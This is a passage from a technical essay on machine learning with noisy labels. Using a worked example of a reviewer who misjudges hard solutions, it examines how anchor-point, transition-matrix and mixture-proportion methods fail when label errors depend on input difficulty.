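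3. They generated artificial labels with the same average transition matrix but no dependence on the image, and counted those too.
4. They compared the distance between human and artificial frequencies with the distance between two sets of artificial frequencies, which differ only by chance.

The human labels were much further from the artificial ones than chance would allow. If class-level noise held, the probability of so large a difference (the p-value) would be 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶ for CIFAR-10N and 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for CIFAR-100N. The exact values deserve little weight because they rely on repeated measurements that are not independent. Wei and colleagues repeated the measurement ten times with altered images but the same human labels.

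When the classes were tested individually, nine of the ten in CIFAR-10N showed the effect, with cars the exception. Only about half of the CIFAR-100N classes did, and Wei and colleagues conclude that errors in the rest may depend only on the class. But the effect may also be present in those classes, because the test could easily miss a real difference in CIFAR-100N, where a cluster contains only about 100 images, compared with about 1,000 in CIFAR-10N.

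Some CIFAR-100N "errors" are also not errors. A photograph of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", but workers tended to choose "man". Such pictures make the labels depend on the image even if every worker sees clearly what is in it. Determinate truth fails for these pictures, and the test can't distinguish this from mistakes. The problem should be smaller in CIFAR-10N, where the classes are mutually exclusive.

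CIFAR-100N also contains classes that are hard as a whole. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. If all shrews were equally hard to recognise, this would be the exception in which difficulty depends only on class.

Label errors that depend on the image can lower a trained network's accuracy. Wei and colleagues trained networks on the human labels and on artificial labels with the same average matrix. With one worker's CIFAR-10N labels, forward correction reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 91.7% on the artificial labels. On CIFAR-100 the two results were almost equal, at 57.0% and 56.9%, so dependence on the image does not always reduce accuracy by the same amount.

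The clusters group images by appearance, not difficulty, so the test shows that error rates vary within a class but not that harder images cause the variation. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, vary difficulty directly. They blur, distort or otherwise degrade an image in steps and have a group of classifiers label each version. They optionally keep only images that every classifier got right at the start, so that any later disagreement must come from the damage. With less contrast, a dog begins to look like a black cat, and with thicker strokes, a handwritten 4 begins to look like a 9. The likely label changes while the true class stays the same, which class-level noise does not allow. The labellers are programs, though, and the most degraded images may no longer have a determinate answer.

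### A test on sellers' keywords

Chen, Ye and colleagues, in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, use a different test that doesn't require a true label for every input. It starts from a limit on prediction. Under class-level noise, once you know the true class of an image, the image contains no further information about its noisy label. The best you can do is predict the most common label for that class each time. Your error rate then has a floor,

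1 − Σᵢ wᵢ · maxⱼ Tᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is the share of inputs in class i. If a model predicts the noisy labels of new inputs with fewer errors than this, class-level noise is false.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to Clothing1M, which contains one million pictures from shopping sites in 14 classes. They trained a network on half of the noisy data and had it predict the labels of the other half. It was wrong on 16.1% of these images, while the floor was about 38.2%. They calculate that the probability of such a gap under class-level noise is below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰.

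That calculation treats the matrix and the class shares as exact, but both are estimated from a smaller set of images with corrected labels. Still, the gap is too wide for moderate errors in those estimates to explain. The network could have gained 22 percentage points only if at least 22% of the images had a label that was more probable than the usual one for their class. Many of the wrong labels were therefore predictable from the picture.

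However, the labels were assigned automatically from keywords in the sellers' text, not by people judging pictures. Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), who built the dataset in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, had already found class-level noise "too strong" an assumption for it, because hoodies mislabelled as windbreakers or jackets often look alike. They attribute this to sellers' habits in naming similar clothes. The result is good evidence against class-level noise in web data, but weaker evidence about reviewers.

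For the 1,000 solutions, the floor is 13.6%. Someone who knew the reviewer's habits would predict the true verdict on easy solutions, and be wrong on 2% of them, and the false verdict on hard solutions, and be wrong on 40%. The overall error rate of these predictions is 9.6%, which is below the floor, so the test can detect this reviewer. It cannot detect the reviewer whose error rate rises towards that of guessing. That reviewer misjudges 7% of easy and 40% of hard solutions, so the true verdict is always the best prediction, and it is wrong exactly 13.6% of the time. The test therefore detects systematic errors but misses milder violations of class-level noise.

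Both tests need correct labels for the hard inputs. Wei and colleagues needed the true label of every image and a network trained on those labels. Chen and colleagues needed enough corrected labels to estimate the average matrix and the class shares. A team with trusted labels for only the easy solutions would estimate an error rate of 2%, set the floor at 2%, and see nothing suspicious in a prediction error of 9.6%.

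### Letting the matrix vary

One matrix per input is too much to estimate from single labels. One compromise, *group-dependent noise*, allows one matrix for each group of inputs, such as people of different ages. For the 1,000 solutions, two groups, easy and hard, would be enough.

Liu and colleagues show that anchor points are not necessary if the groups are known. Instead, the inputs must have several measurable features that each carry information about the true class and are independent of one another given the class. Each feature then works like an additional noisy label. With two classes, two such features and one label per input are enough to identify each group's matrix. For solutions, one feature might be whether the formulas pass a numerical spot check, and another whether the cited theorems exist. These features must remain informative on the hard solutions where the reviewer's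 judgment fails.

Even then, the matrix is identifiable only up to swapping the class names. In the hard group, an error rate of 60% fits the data as well as a rate of 40% with "correct" and "flawed" swapped. An analyst who assumes that most labels are right will choose 40% and get all 200 hard verdicts wrong. The analyst could use the easy group to identify the right rate, but only by also assuming that the features relate to correctness in the same way in both groups.

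Someone also has to know which solutions are hard for this reviewer. Length might be a rough guide. If the 200 longest solutions contained 120 hard ones and 80 easy ones, the group's average error rate would be 36.8%. Judging by the group's matrix, most of the labels would be right, but the reviewer gets most of the 120 hard ones wrong, so the original problem would remain within the group. If nobody knows the groups, Liu and colleagues' result requires seven features instead of two when there are two groups and two classes.

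A model can also learn from trusted labels which inputs are hard. Xiao and colleagues train a second network to predict whether an image's label is right, randomly wrong or confused with a similar class. For two clear pictures of T-shirts, the network estimated the chance of a right label at 91% and 82%. For two that resemble chiffon tops, the estimates were 24% and 31%. This approach doesn't need anchor points, but it needs images with both a noisy and a corrected label. Xiao and colleagues corrected 72,409 labels by hand for their dataset.

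*Part-dependent noise* tries to do without knowledge of the groups. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, start from the idea that people recognise things by their parts. They describe each input as a weighted mixture of r parts, give each part j its own matrix Pʲ, and combine these with the same weights hⱼ(x):

T(x) ≈ h₁(x) · P¹ + … + hᵣ(x) · Pʳ.

The weights come from the features of a network trained on the noisy labels, so nobody has to say which inputs are difficult. But error rates must depend on the visible composition of the input. This is plausible for a photograph in which a blurred wing makes a bird hard to recognise, but less so for a proof whose steps all look familiar and fail only in combination.

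Xia and colleagues concede that their assumptions might be strong, and add a correction term for cases where they fail. On CIFAR-10 with half of the labels wrong, their method was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the best alternatives. But they generated the wrong labels by drawing each image's error rate at random, regardless of its content. The image influenced only which wrong label it received, so the experiment doesn't test errors that become more common as images get harder to label.

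The method also needs more anchor points than estimating class-level noise does, at least r for each class. Suppose the solutions consist of two parts, easy material and hard material. A flawed solution with only easy material reveals the 2% error rate, and one with only hard material reveals the 60% rate. Two anchor points of the first kind do not determine the 60% rate. So at least one anchor point in each class must contain hard material, and someone must know its true class. If no one does, Xia and colleagues choose anchor points by their noisy posteriors instead, and for this reviewer the most extreme values, 0.98 and 0.02, all belong to easy solutions.

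## Do anchor points survive?

A method based on anchor points works only if the anchor points exist, they can be found from the noisy labels, and the error rate at an anchor point also holds for the other inputs of its class. If a reviewer gets most hard inputs wrong, whether clean anchor points survive depends on which of these conditions is meant.

### Existence

Anchor points are defined by the clean posterior alone, so reviewing errors cannot destroy them. A proof with a gap is an anchor point for the flawed class even if every reviewer passes it. The 200 hard solutions are therefore anchor points too.

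Anchor points are missing only where the truth itself is uncertain. Suppose the reviewer judges whether explanations are clear, and competent readers disagree about every one, so the clean posteriors run from 0.1 to 0.9. Neither class then has an anchor point, and reading the error rate off the extremes would give 10% even if the reviewer added no errors.

*Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* tests what happens when likely anchor points are removed. The researchers took out the 20% of images in each CIFAR-100 class with the highest estimated clean posteriors, then corrupted about half of the remaining labels. The accuracy of forward correction fell from 44.7% to 39.3%. But removing images also leaves less training data. Of two methods that use no transition matrix, Decoupling fell almost as much, from 29.2% to 24.0%, while Co-teaching lost only 1.3 percentage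 points. It is therefore hard to say how much of forward correction's drop came from the missing anchor points. On MNIST, where many of the remaining digits were still unmistakable, its accuracy hardly changed.

### Finding them

The usual rule, which picks the solutions with the most extreme noisy posteriors as anchor points, works for the reviewer who misjudges 2% of easy solutions and 60% of hard ones, because the solutions it picks are easy ones of the right class.

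The rule can fail if one class has no easy members. Suppose all 500 flawed solutions are hard, but 400 of the correct solutions are still easy and 100 hard, and the reviewer's error rates stay the same. The last column of the table shows the method's results from the extremes.

| Solutions | Chance of the label "correct" | Estimated chance of being correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, correct (400) | 0.98 | 1 |
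| Hard, correct (100) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Hard, flawed (500) | 0.60 | 0.34 |

The solutions most likely to be labeled "flawed" are now correct. The method treats them as certainly flawed, so it estimates that the reviewer passes 40% of flawed solutions, when the true figure is 60%.

If we count every solution with an estimate below one half as flawed, 900 of the 1,000 verdicts are still right. This is luck. On the noisy posterior, that cutoff is 0.69, midway between the highest and lowest values, and the flawed solutions happen to lie below it at 0.60. If the reviewer rejected more than 20% of the easy correct solutions, the cutoff would drop below 0.60 and all 500 flawed solutions would count as correct. The usual safeguard, checking that the average error rates of the two classes add up to less than one, would not catch the problem because the rates are 13.6% and 60%.

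Under determinate truth, there is a simple condition for when the search succeeds. A flawed solution has the noisy posterior ρ₋(x), and a correct one has 1 − ρ₊(x). The lowest value belongs to a flawed solution if

lowest ρ₋ among flawed solutions + highest ρ₊ among correct solutions < 1.

In the original example the sum is 0.02 + 0.60 = 0.62, and in the modified one it is 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20. The condition for finding an anchor point of the correct class is the same with the classes exchanged. A few easy flawed solutions are enough to keep the search for flawed anchor points from failing, unless the reviewer rejects some correct solutions almost every time. A reviewer who passes whatever looks sound rarely causes this failure, because they reject few correct solutions. Even if all the flawed solutions were hard and this reviewer passed 90% of them, the sum would be only 0.92.

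### The error rate of the easiest inputs

Even a correctly identified anchor point gives just the error rate at that input. That rate equals the rate for the whole class only under class-level noise. For the reviewer with systematic errors in both directions, an easy anchor point gives an error rate of 2% and a hard one gives 60%, while the class average is 13.6%.

Under determinate truth, the noisy posterior of a flawed solution equals the reviewer's error rate on it, so the flawed solution with the lowest noisy posterior is the one the reviewer misjudges least often. Whenever the search for the lowest noisy posterior finds an input in the right class, the estimator therefore returns the error rate on the easiest inputs in that class.

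Much the same holds when the truth is uncertain. The method that Liu and Tao propose relies on the noisy posterior never falling below the error rate. When error rates differ between inputs, the identity that links the two posteriors becomes

n(x) = ρ₋(x) + (1 − ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x)) · c(x).

If the two error rates at x add up to no more than one, the last term cannot be negative, and n(x) is at least ρ₋(x). So the bound still holds, but each noisy posterior now limits only the error rate at its own input. If this is true of every input, then

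lowest n(x) ≥ lowest ρ₋(x),

and the two sides are equal if an anchor point for the flawed class has the lowest error rate. The estimator takes a bound that applies to the easiest input and uses it for all the others.

The table applies this to the four imaginary reviewers of the original 1,000 solutions, each of whom makes 136 mistakes.

| Reviewer | Estimated error rate (correct / flawed) | True average (correct / flawed) | Estimated mistakes |
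|---|---|---|---|
| Errors spread evenly | 13.6% / 13.6% | 13.6% / 13.6% | 136 |
| Errors that rise towards guessing | 7% / 7% | 13.6% / 13.6% | 70 |
| Systematic errors | 2% / 2% | 13.6% / 13.6% | 20 |
| Systematic errors in one direction | 2% / 9% | 2% / 25.2% | 55 |

For the reviewer with systematic errors in both directions, the method overlooks 85% of the mistakes, so correcting the labels with an error rate of 2% changes almost nothing. Hard correct solutions still get an estimated 0.40 chance of being correct and hard flawed ones 0.60, which makes all 200 hard verdicts wrong. For the reviewer who errs in one direction, the method gives each hard flawed solution a 91% chance of being correct. Among the three reviewers whose errors depend on difficulty, the method reaches the right verdict on every hard solution only for the one whose error rate rises towards that of guessing. Its confidence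 in those verdicts is low, with an estimated chance of being correct of 0.62 for correct solutions and 0.38 for flawed ones.

The problem remains if the minimum is replaced with a percentile, as Patrini and colleagues do to limit the effect of outliers. For the reviewer with systematic errors in both directions, the lowest 40% of solutions all have a noisy posterior of 0.02. The next value, 0.40, belongs to hard correct solutions, so a less extreme percentile would select solutions from the wrong class before it reached the hard flawed ones.

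If truth is determinate and the search lands in the right class, the estimate is still a useful lower limit on the reviewer's average error rate for that class.

### A limit on every method

Perhaps a cleverer method could get more out of the same labels. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that no method can do so in general. They let error rates vary freely with the input and the class, except that the two rates at any input may add up to at most ρ, which is below one. They measure a classifier by its excess risk, which is how much more often it errs on true labels than the best possible classifier does. For any method that learns from noisy labels alone, and any number of those labels, there is a case in which

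expected excess risk ≥ ρ / 16.

The bound holds even though Im and Grigas assume that anchor points for both classes occur with positive probability. They also assume a margin condition, which limits how many inputs have a clean posterior close to one half. Under class-level noise, these assumptions are enough to learn the best classifier from noisy labels.

The proof describes two worlds that produce identical noisy data:

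1. There are three kinds of input, a, b and c. Inputs of kind a are always positive and those of kind c are always negative, so both classes have anchor points. Three quarters of all inputs are of kind b.
2. In the first world, an input of kind b is positive with probability 1 / (2 − ρ). The supervisor mislabels a share ρ/2 of the positives of this kind and none of the negatives.
3. In the second world, an input of kind b is positive with probability (1 − ρ) / (2 − ρ). Here the supervisor mislabels a share ρ/2 of the negatives and none of the positives.
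4. In both worlds, the noisy posterior at b is exactly one half. The labels at a and c have the same distribution in both worlds too.

When ρ = 0.4, two cases are possible for solutions of kind b. In the first, 62.5% of the solutions are correct and the reviewer rejects a fifth of the correct ones. In the second, 37.5% are correct and the reviewer passes a fifth of the flawed ones. Half of the solutions are labeled "correct" in both cases, so the learner gets the same data, but the best verdict for kind b is "correct" in the first case and "flawed" in the second. Anchor points at a and c reveal the error rates there, but those rates give no information about the error rates at b.

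Choosing the wrong verdict for b lowers accuracy by 0.75 × (0.625 − 0.375), or about 19 percentage points. Every method is wrong in one world as often as it is right in the other, so it loses at least 9 points on average over the two worlds. The theorem gives a lower bound of only 2.5 points for this ρ, because Im and Grigas use a general inequality that is looser than this direct count.

The margin condition is weaker here than it appears. Three quarters of the inputs are at b, where the clean posterior approaches one half as ρ shrinks. The construction then meets the condition only if the condition's constant is allowed to grow. The theorem is therefore most convincing when the noise is substantial.

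A more important limitation is that the truth at b is uncertain, whereas each of the 1,000 solutions is definitely correct or flawed. But the argument also works when the truth is definite, if error rates can exceed one half. Suppose all solutions of kind b are correct in one world, where the reviewer rejects 40% of them, and all are flawed in the other, where the reviewer passes 60%. The labels are again identical, and every solution is now an anchor point. If every error rate were below one half, the most common label would always be right, so the labels would differ between the two worlds. The hard solutions are therefore unrecoverable here because the reviewer's errors can be systematic, not merely frequent.

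Im and Grigas also prove an upper bound: given enough data, training on the noisy labels without any correction has an excess risk of at most about 3ρ compared with the best classifier of the type being trained. Both bounds are proportional to ρ, and Im and Grigas conclude that more sophisticated methods are unnecessary without further assumptions. That goes too far as practical advice, because the bounds differ by a factor of 48, which leaves room for large improvements. The upper bound also gives no information once ρ exceeds one third, since no classifier can err more than 100% of the time, and the lower bound describes only a worst case. The loss on a particular dataset depends on the relative signal strength, which is how much of the clean signal remains in the labels at each input.

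### Doing without exact anchor points

Several methods relax the anchor-point requirement, but most still assume that noise depends only on the class. T-Revision, proposed in *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?*, first estimates the matrix from the inputs with the highest noisy posteriors, as usual. It then learns an adjustment to every entry together with the classifier. In this second stage, it weights each example by the ratio of its label's predicted clean probability to its predicted noisy probability, so labels that look like errors count for less.

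On CIFAR-100 with about half of the labels wrong, the revision raised accuracy from 44.0% to 50.2%, and from 39.3% to 44.8% when the likely anchor points were removed. The gain was no larger without anchor points, which suggests that the revision mostly corrects ordinary estimation errors. The accompanying theorem limits the gap between training and test error, but does not show that the revised matrix approaches the true one. Errors that grow with difficulty pose a more basic problem, because the revision still produces a single matrix, and no single matrix contains both the 2% and the 60%.

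*Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves that its method finds the true matrix under a weaker condition than anchor points. With three classes, the noisy posteriors of all inputs lie inside a triangle whose corners are the noisy-label probabilities for each true class. Anchor points sit on the corners. Without them, many triangles fit around the data, and Li and colleagues choose the smallest by training the classifier and the matrix together, with a penalty on the matrix's volume.

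The smallest triangle is the true one if the clean posteriors are "sufficiently scattered", which roughly means that the region they span contains the circle touching all three sides of the triangle of possible clean posteriors. Some posteriors must therefore lie on each side of that triangle, where one class is ruled out, but none has to lie at a corner, where only one class is left. On CIFAR-100, with 45% of each class relabelled as one other class, the method reached 58.9% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for the best alternative.

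With two classes, however, the condition is no longer relaxed, because ruling out one class makes the other certain. Li and colleagues therefore claim a weaker condition only for more than two classes. The triangle becomes an interval, and the shortest one containing all the noisy posteriors runs from the lowest to the highest. For the reviewer with systematic errors in both directions, that interval is 0.02 to 0.98, so the method again returns an error rate of 2%.

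Zhang and colleagues still need anchor points to exist, but they don't have to find them. Any label noise left in a model's supposedly clean predictions pulls the predictions for different inputs closer together, so they favour the solution whose predictions are furthest apart. With two classes, this stretches the predictions until the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which again gives the error rate of the easiest inputs. Like Li and colleagues, they assume class-level noise.

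*Learning with Instance-Dependent Noisy Labels by Anchor Hallucination* (2024) drops that assumption and treats easy and hard inputs differently. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network briefly and select the images whose labels it fits best, by default 60% of the data, balanced across classes. The method assumes that these images are easy and their labels correct.
2. Combine the internal features of two easy images from different classes into an artificial "anchor" that lies between them but closer to the first, and give it the first image's label.
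3. Let the artificial anchors nearest to each hard image vote on its label.
4. Train on the easy images and the relabelled hard ones, using the remaining images without their labels.

These anchors are guesses at what hard members of a class look like. For example, aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 are usually in the sky and ships on water, so an aeroplane on water is hard to classify. Combining features of aeroplanes and ships may produce something similar. These anchors are not anchor points in the earlier sense, and they are not used to estimate a transition matrix.

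The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, generating the errors from a trained network's outputs so that they depended on the image. Selecting easy images in a balanced way raised accuracy from 86.2% to 89.8%, and relabelling hard ones raised it further to 92.5%. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, which uses a wrong human label wherever any of the three workers gave one, the method reached 93.5%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training and 80.5% for the minimum-volume method.

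Most of that advantage probably doesn't come from dropping the assumption of class-level noise. DivideMix, an older method designed for errors that don't depend on the image, scored 92.6% on the same labels. Both methods select labels that the network fits easily and use the other images without their labels, which seems to matter more than the model of the errors. The reported accuracy for anchor hallucination may also be slightly too high, since it is the best reached on the test images.

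For the reviewer with systematic errors in both directions, the first step should work well, because 98% of the labels on easy solutions are right. The vote is riskier because it relies on a form of clusterability, the assumption that inputs with similar features share a true class. An aeroplane on water still shares features such as wings with other aeroplanes, but a flawed proof may pass review precisely because it resembles a correct one. Its nearest anchors would then be labelled "correct", and the vote would confirm the reviewer's mistake. Trusted labels on hard solutions could expose this. The method already needs a small set of trusted labels to decide how many images count as easy and how close an anchor must be to get a vote.

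## Does mutual irreducibility survive?

Mutual irreducibility survives reviewers' errors if every solution is definitely correct or definitely flawed. It depends only on the distributions of truly correct solutions, P₁, and truly flawed ones, P₀. Under this condition, no solution occurs in both classes, so neither distribution can contain a share of the other. Reviewers pass hard flawed solutions because they often look like correct ones, but these errors don't change P₁ or P₀.

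Even overlapping classes can be mutually irreducible. Suppose a program receives only a summary of each solution, in which hard correct and hard flawed solutions look identical. The classes would then overlap on the hard solutions, which make up a fifth of each. But any share of P₁ includes four easy correct solutions for every hard one, and P₀ has no easy correct solutions, so P₀ contains no share of P₁. Likewise, P₁ contains no share of P₀.

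### The contamination model fails instead

The contamination model requires the correct solutions in the pile marked "flawed" to be a fair sample of all correct solutions. The reviewer with systematic errors in both directions misjudges 2% of easy solutions and 60% of hard ones. This produces two piles of 500, each with 68 solutions (13.6%) that belong in the other. The table compares the pile marked "flawed" with what the model predicts for a pile containing 13.6% correct solutions.

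| Solutions in the pile marked "flawed" | Predicted by the model | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, flawed | 346 | 392 |
| Hard, flawed | 86 | 40 |
| Easy, correct | 54 | 8 |
| Hard, correct | 14 | 60 |

Hard solutions make up 20% of all correct solutions but 88% of the correct ones in this pile. No single contamination proportion fits both counts, because the 8 easy correct solutions would require 2% and the 60 hard ones would require 60%.

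A formula from a neighbouring field shows why. In *positive-unlabeled learning*, the labels mark some members of one class and leave everything else unlabelled, as when medical records list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones they have missed. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show that if the chance of being labelled varies with the input, the labelled members are a biased sample of their class. The same derivation works for mislabelled solutions:

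distribution of mislabelled correct solutions = (ρ₊(x) / average ρ₊) · P₁(x).

Here the average error rate is 13.6%, so hard solutions are about 4.4 times (60 / 13.6) as common among the mislabelled correct solutions as among all correct ones. The factor equals one everywhere only if ρ₊ is the same for every correct solution, meaning the noise is class-level.

### What the method estimates

Blanchard and colleagues find the contamination by *mixture proportion estimation*. This is the task of estimating how much of a distribution H a mixture F contains, given samples of both but none of the rest of F. They first rewrite each pile as a mixture of one pure class and the other pile, so that they have samples of both F and H. They then look for the largest share of H that F could contain, which is the smallest ratio of the two densities:

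κ(F | H) = smallest value of F(x) / H(x), over all x that occur in H.

The smallest ratio sets the limit because removing H from F must stop when any kind of input runs out. For this reviewer, the pile marked "correct" contains 392 easy correct solutions and the one marked "flawed" contains 8. Removing 8 / 392 (0.02 / 0.98, or 2.04%) of the first pile from the second uses up all 8. Removing more would leave a negative number of easy correct solutions, even though most of the 60 hard correct ones are still there. The other direction gives the same value.

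Blanchard and colleagues convert the two ratios, κ₀ and κ₁, into contamination proportions:

π₀ = κ₀ · (1 − κ₁) / (1 − κ₀ · κ₁),

and likewise for π₁ with the ratios exchanged. The result is exactly 2% for each pile instead of 13.6%, again the error rate on the easiest solutions. Their estimator based on the trade-off curve wouldn't help, because it measures the slope at one end of the curve, and with unlimited data this slope is the same smallest ratio.

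If the reviewer made all 136 mistakes on hard solutions and none on easy ones, the smallest ratio would be zero. The method would then estimate zero contamination and return the labels unchanged.

The reviewer with systematic errors in one direction passes 90% of hard flawed solutions. For this reviewer, the estimate for the pile marked "flawed" is 3.1%, against a true figure of 2.6%. The estimate for the pile marked "correct" is 6.0%, against a true figure of 20.5%. This large underestimate is in the pile that matters most to someone who wants to use the approved solutions.

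### A wrong answer that fits perfectly

Blanchard and colleagues prove that for any two piles with different distributions, whatever produced them, there is exactly one solution with mutually irreducible classes and a total contamination below one. The model therefore fits any such pair, even when its assumptions are false.

For the reviewer with systematic errors in both directions, that solution has a "correct" class of 400 easy correct solutions, about 40 hard correct ones and about 60 hard flawed ones. The "flawed" class is its mirror image. Mixing the two classes with 2% contamination reproduces both piles exactly. The classes are also mutually irreducible, since each contains easy solutions that the other lacks. More labels from the same reviewer would not expose the error, because they would only confirm the composition of the piles.

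The recovered classes overlap because hard solutions of both kinds appear in each. An analyst could easily mistake this overlap for a property of the solutions themselves, especially since the method is designed to allow overlapping classes. Someone who insists that every solution is either correct or incorrect would have reason to be suspicious, but would need to measure the overlap accurately.

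This *maximally denoised* solution has the highest total contamination of all the solutions with a total below one, and it makes the two classes as different as possible. Its total here is only 4%, while the actual contamination of the two piles adds up to 27.2%. So no solution of the contamination model describes what this reviewer did, and choosing a different one would not correct the error.

Blanchard and colleagues also prove that the choice of this solution is forced. Any rule for recovering clean classes must choose it if the rule meets four requirements:

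- It gives an answer for every pair of different piles.
- Exchanging the piles exchanges the answers.
- For given classes, a small change in the true contamination never makes the estimated contamination jump.
- If the rule ever returns a pair of classes as clean, it returns the same pair after slight contamination.

The theorem assumes the contamination model, since "contamination" in the last two requirements means adding a fair sample of the other class. It therefore doesn't show that mutual irreducibility is the right condition when errors depend on difficulty. But any better rule within the model would have to violate one of the four requirements. Blanchard and colleagues mention assuming that the classes are bell curves, which violates the first requirement because the rule then works only for piles of that form.

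A third pile can show that the two-class model is wrong. *Decontamination of Mutual Contamination Models* (Katz-Samuels, Blanchard and Scott, 2019) points out that three piles cannot all be mixtures of the same two classes if none of them is a weighted combination of the others. Suppose the reviewer could also answer "unsure" and did so only for hard solutions. No weighting of the "correct" and "flawed" piles would cancel all their easy solutions, so two classes could not explain the three piles. The analyst would still not know which hard solutions were flawed.

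Another check uses the features of the inputs. Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, agree that samples of the mixtures alone cannot generally test irreducibility or the existence of anchor sets. They assume instead that each class has a pair of features that are independent within that class. For solutions, these might be text length and the number of diagrams. Their method searches for weighted combinations of the piles, allowing negative weights, in which the two features are independent, then checks that independence on new samples.

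No combination of this reviewer's two piles equals either true class, so the check would probably fail. That would be a useful warning, but the analyst couldn't tell whether the features were dependent or the piles were not mixtures of the same classes. The method still assumes that the piles are mixtures of the same classes.

### When irreducibility does fail

Irreducibility fails if no input comes close to belonging to a class with certainty. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting purchases from a customer's age and income, which never make a purchase certain. In its example from radiation detection, background radiation covers every energy that the source of interest emits, so no measured energy proves that a particle came from the source.

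Mutual irreducibility can also fail for two bell curves with different widths. Suppose one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 2, with centres 3 apart. The wide curve is always at least 11% as high as the narrow one, so the wide class contains an 11% share of the narrow one. With centres 6 apart, the share drops to about 0.1%. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the general rule that a bell curve contains no share of another that has a different centre and is at least as wide. One sentence in Blanchard and colleagues reverses the widths, but their worked example agrees with this rule.

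Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, calculate the resulting error. If the true share of H in the mixture is κ*, and the rest of the mixture itself contains a share β of H, the usual methods return

κ* + (1 − κ*) · β.

With a true contamination of 13.6% and β = 10%, the estimate would be 22.2%. The usual methods therefore overestimate contamination when irreducibility fails. In the examples above, errors concentrated on hard inputs had the opposite effect and led to an underestimate of total contamination. The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible estimate is not evidence that either assumption holds.

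Difficulty can cause such a failure if it affects the program that learns from the labels. In the earlier example, all 500 flawed solutions but only 100 of the 500 correct ones are hard. Suppose the program cannot distinguish hard correct solutions from hard flawed ones. A fifth of the correct class then looks exactly like the flawed class. Even if the reviewer made no mistakes, the method would estimate that 20% of the pile marked "correct" was flawed, which amounts to 100 errors that don't exist. A program that used the full content of each solution would avoid this, because no correct solution is identical to a flawed one.

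### Weaker conditions

Yao and colleagues try to avoid the need for irreducibility by *regrouping*. They look for a region in which H is common and the rest of the mixture is rare, and move the part of the rest that lies there into H. What remains no longer occurs in that region, so it is irreducible with respect to the enlarged H. The estimate is still too high, by (1 − κ*) times the share of the rest that moved, but this error can be much smaller than the original one. In their illustration, the true share is 0.5, the usual methods give 0.7, and regrouping gives about 0.5.

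Zhu and colleagues object that the practical version of regrouping differs from the one in the theorem. Nobody has a sample of the rest of the mixture, so the program moves examples from the whole mixture instead. They prove that this change makes the estimate too low whenever irreducibility holds. Since nobody can check whether it holds, users can't tell whether regrouping will help or do harm.

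Zhu and colleagues' own condition is weaker than irreducibility but requires outside knowledge. Take any set A of inputs that occur in H, and let s be the highest probability, within A, that an input from the mixture came from its H part. Then

κ* = s · smallest value of F(x) / H(x) within A.

Irreducibility is the special case in which A includes everything in H and s is one. The method randomly discards some of the mixture, keeping each input with a probability at least as high as its chance of having come from H. It then applies an ordinary estimator to what is left and multiplies the result by the share it kept. On simulated gamma-ray spectra, this lowered the average error of all four estimators tested, in one case from 0.163 to 0.042, while regrouping raised the error for two of them.

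They suggest that an annotator who is an expert on only some inputs might supply s. Among the 1,000 solutions, those inputs would most likely be the easy ones. Suppose H is a fair sample of correct solutions from trusted labels, and F is the pile marked "flawed" by the reviewer with systematic errors in both directions. If A contains the easy correct solutions, s is 1 and the formula gives 8 / 400, or 2%. If A contains the hard correct solutions, it gives 60 / 100, or 60%. Under the contamination model, both choices of A would give the same answer. The formula replaces irreducibility, but like regrouping, it still requires the correct solutions in the pile to be a fair sample of their class.

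Zhu and colleagues allow for selective errors in one application, where people may underreport a medical condition and the chance that someone who has it reports it can vary from person to person. But the method has to learn these chances from people known to have the condition, and it estimates how many people in a target group would report it, not how many have it. For the reviewer, the corresponding number is the share of solutions marked "flawed", which anyone can count. Their experiment also doesn't test selective reporting, because every true case had the same chance of counting as reported.

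### When errors run in one direction

Positive-unlabeled learning handles selective errors better because it assumes that one kind of mistake never happens. Suppose the reviewer never rejects a correct solution, but finds only 91% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones. Then all 374 solutions marked "flawed" are flawed, and another 126 flawed solutions passed.

Most methods in this field assume that every member of the labelled class has the same chance of getting a label. Bekker and Davis rank four additional conditions that each make it possible to estimate the size of that class, and irreducibility is the weakest. Irreducibility holds here, but the reviewer is not equally likely to catch every flaw. The smallest density ratio therefore gives an estimate of 374 / 0.91, or 411, flawed solutions, when there are actually 500. By this estimate the reviewer missed 37 flaws, but the true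 number is 126.

The *probabilistic gap* model in Bekker and Davis's survey is meant for labels that are more often missing on difficult inputs. It assumes that the chance of a label rises with the difference between the probabilities of the two classes. This difference reflects how uncertain the answer is rather than how hard it is to find. If every solution is definitely correct or flawed, the difference is the same for all flawed solutions, so they all have the same chance of being labeled. The model then cannot represent a reviewer who misses flaws more often in difficult solutions.

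If the chance of finding a flaw can vary freely, the labels leave two quantities mixed together. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) gives the relation, which for the reviewer becomes

chance of the label "flawed" = chance of finding a flaw if there is one × chance that the solution is flawed.

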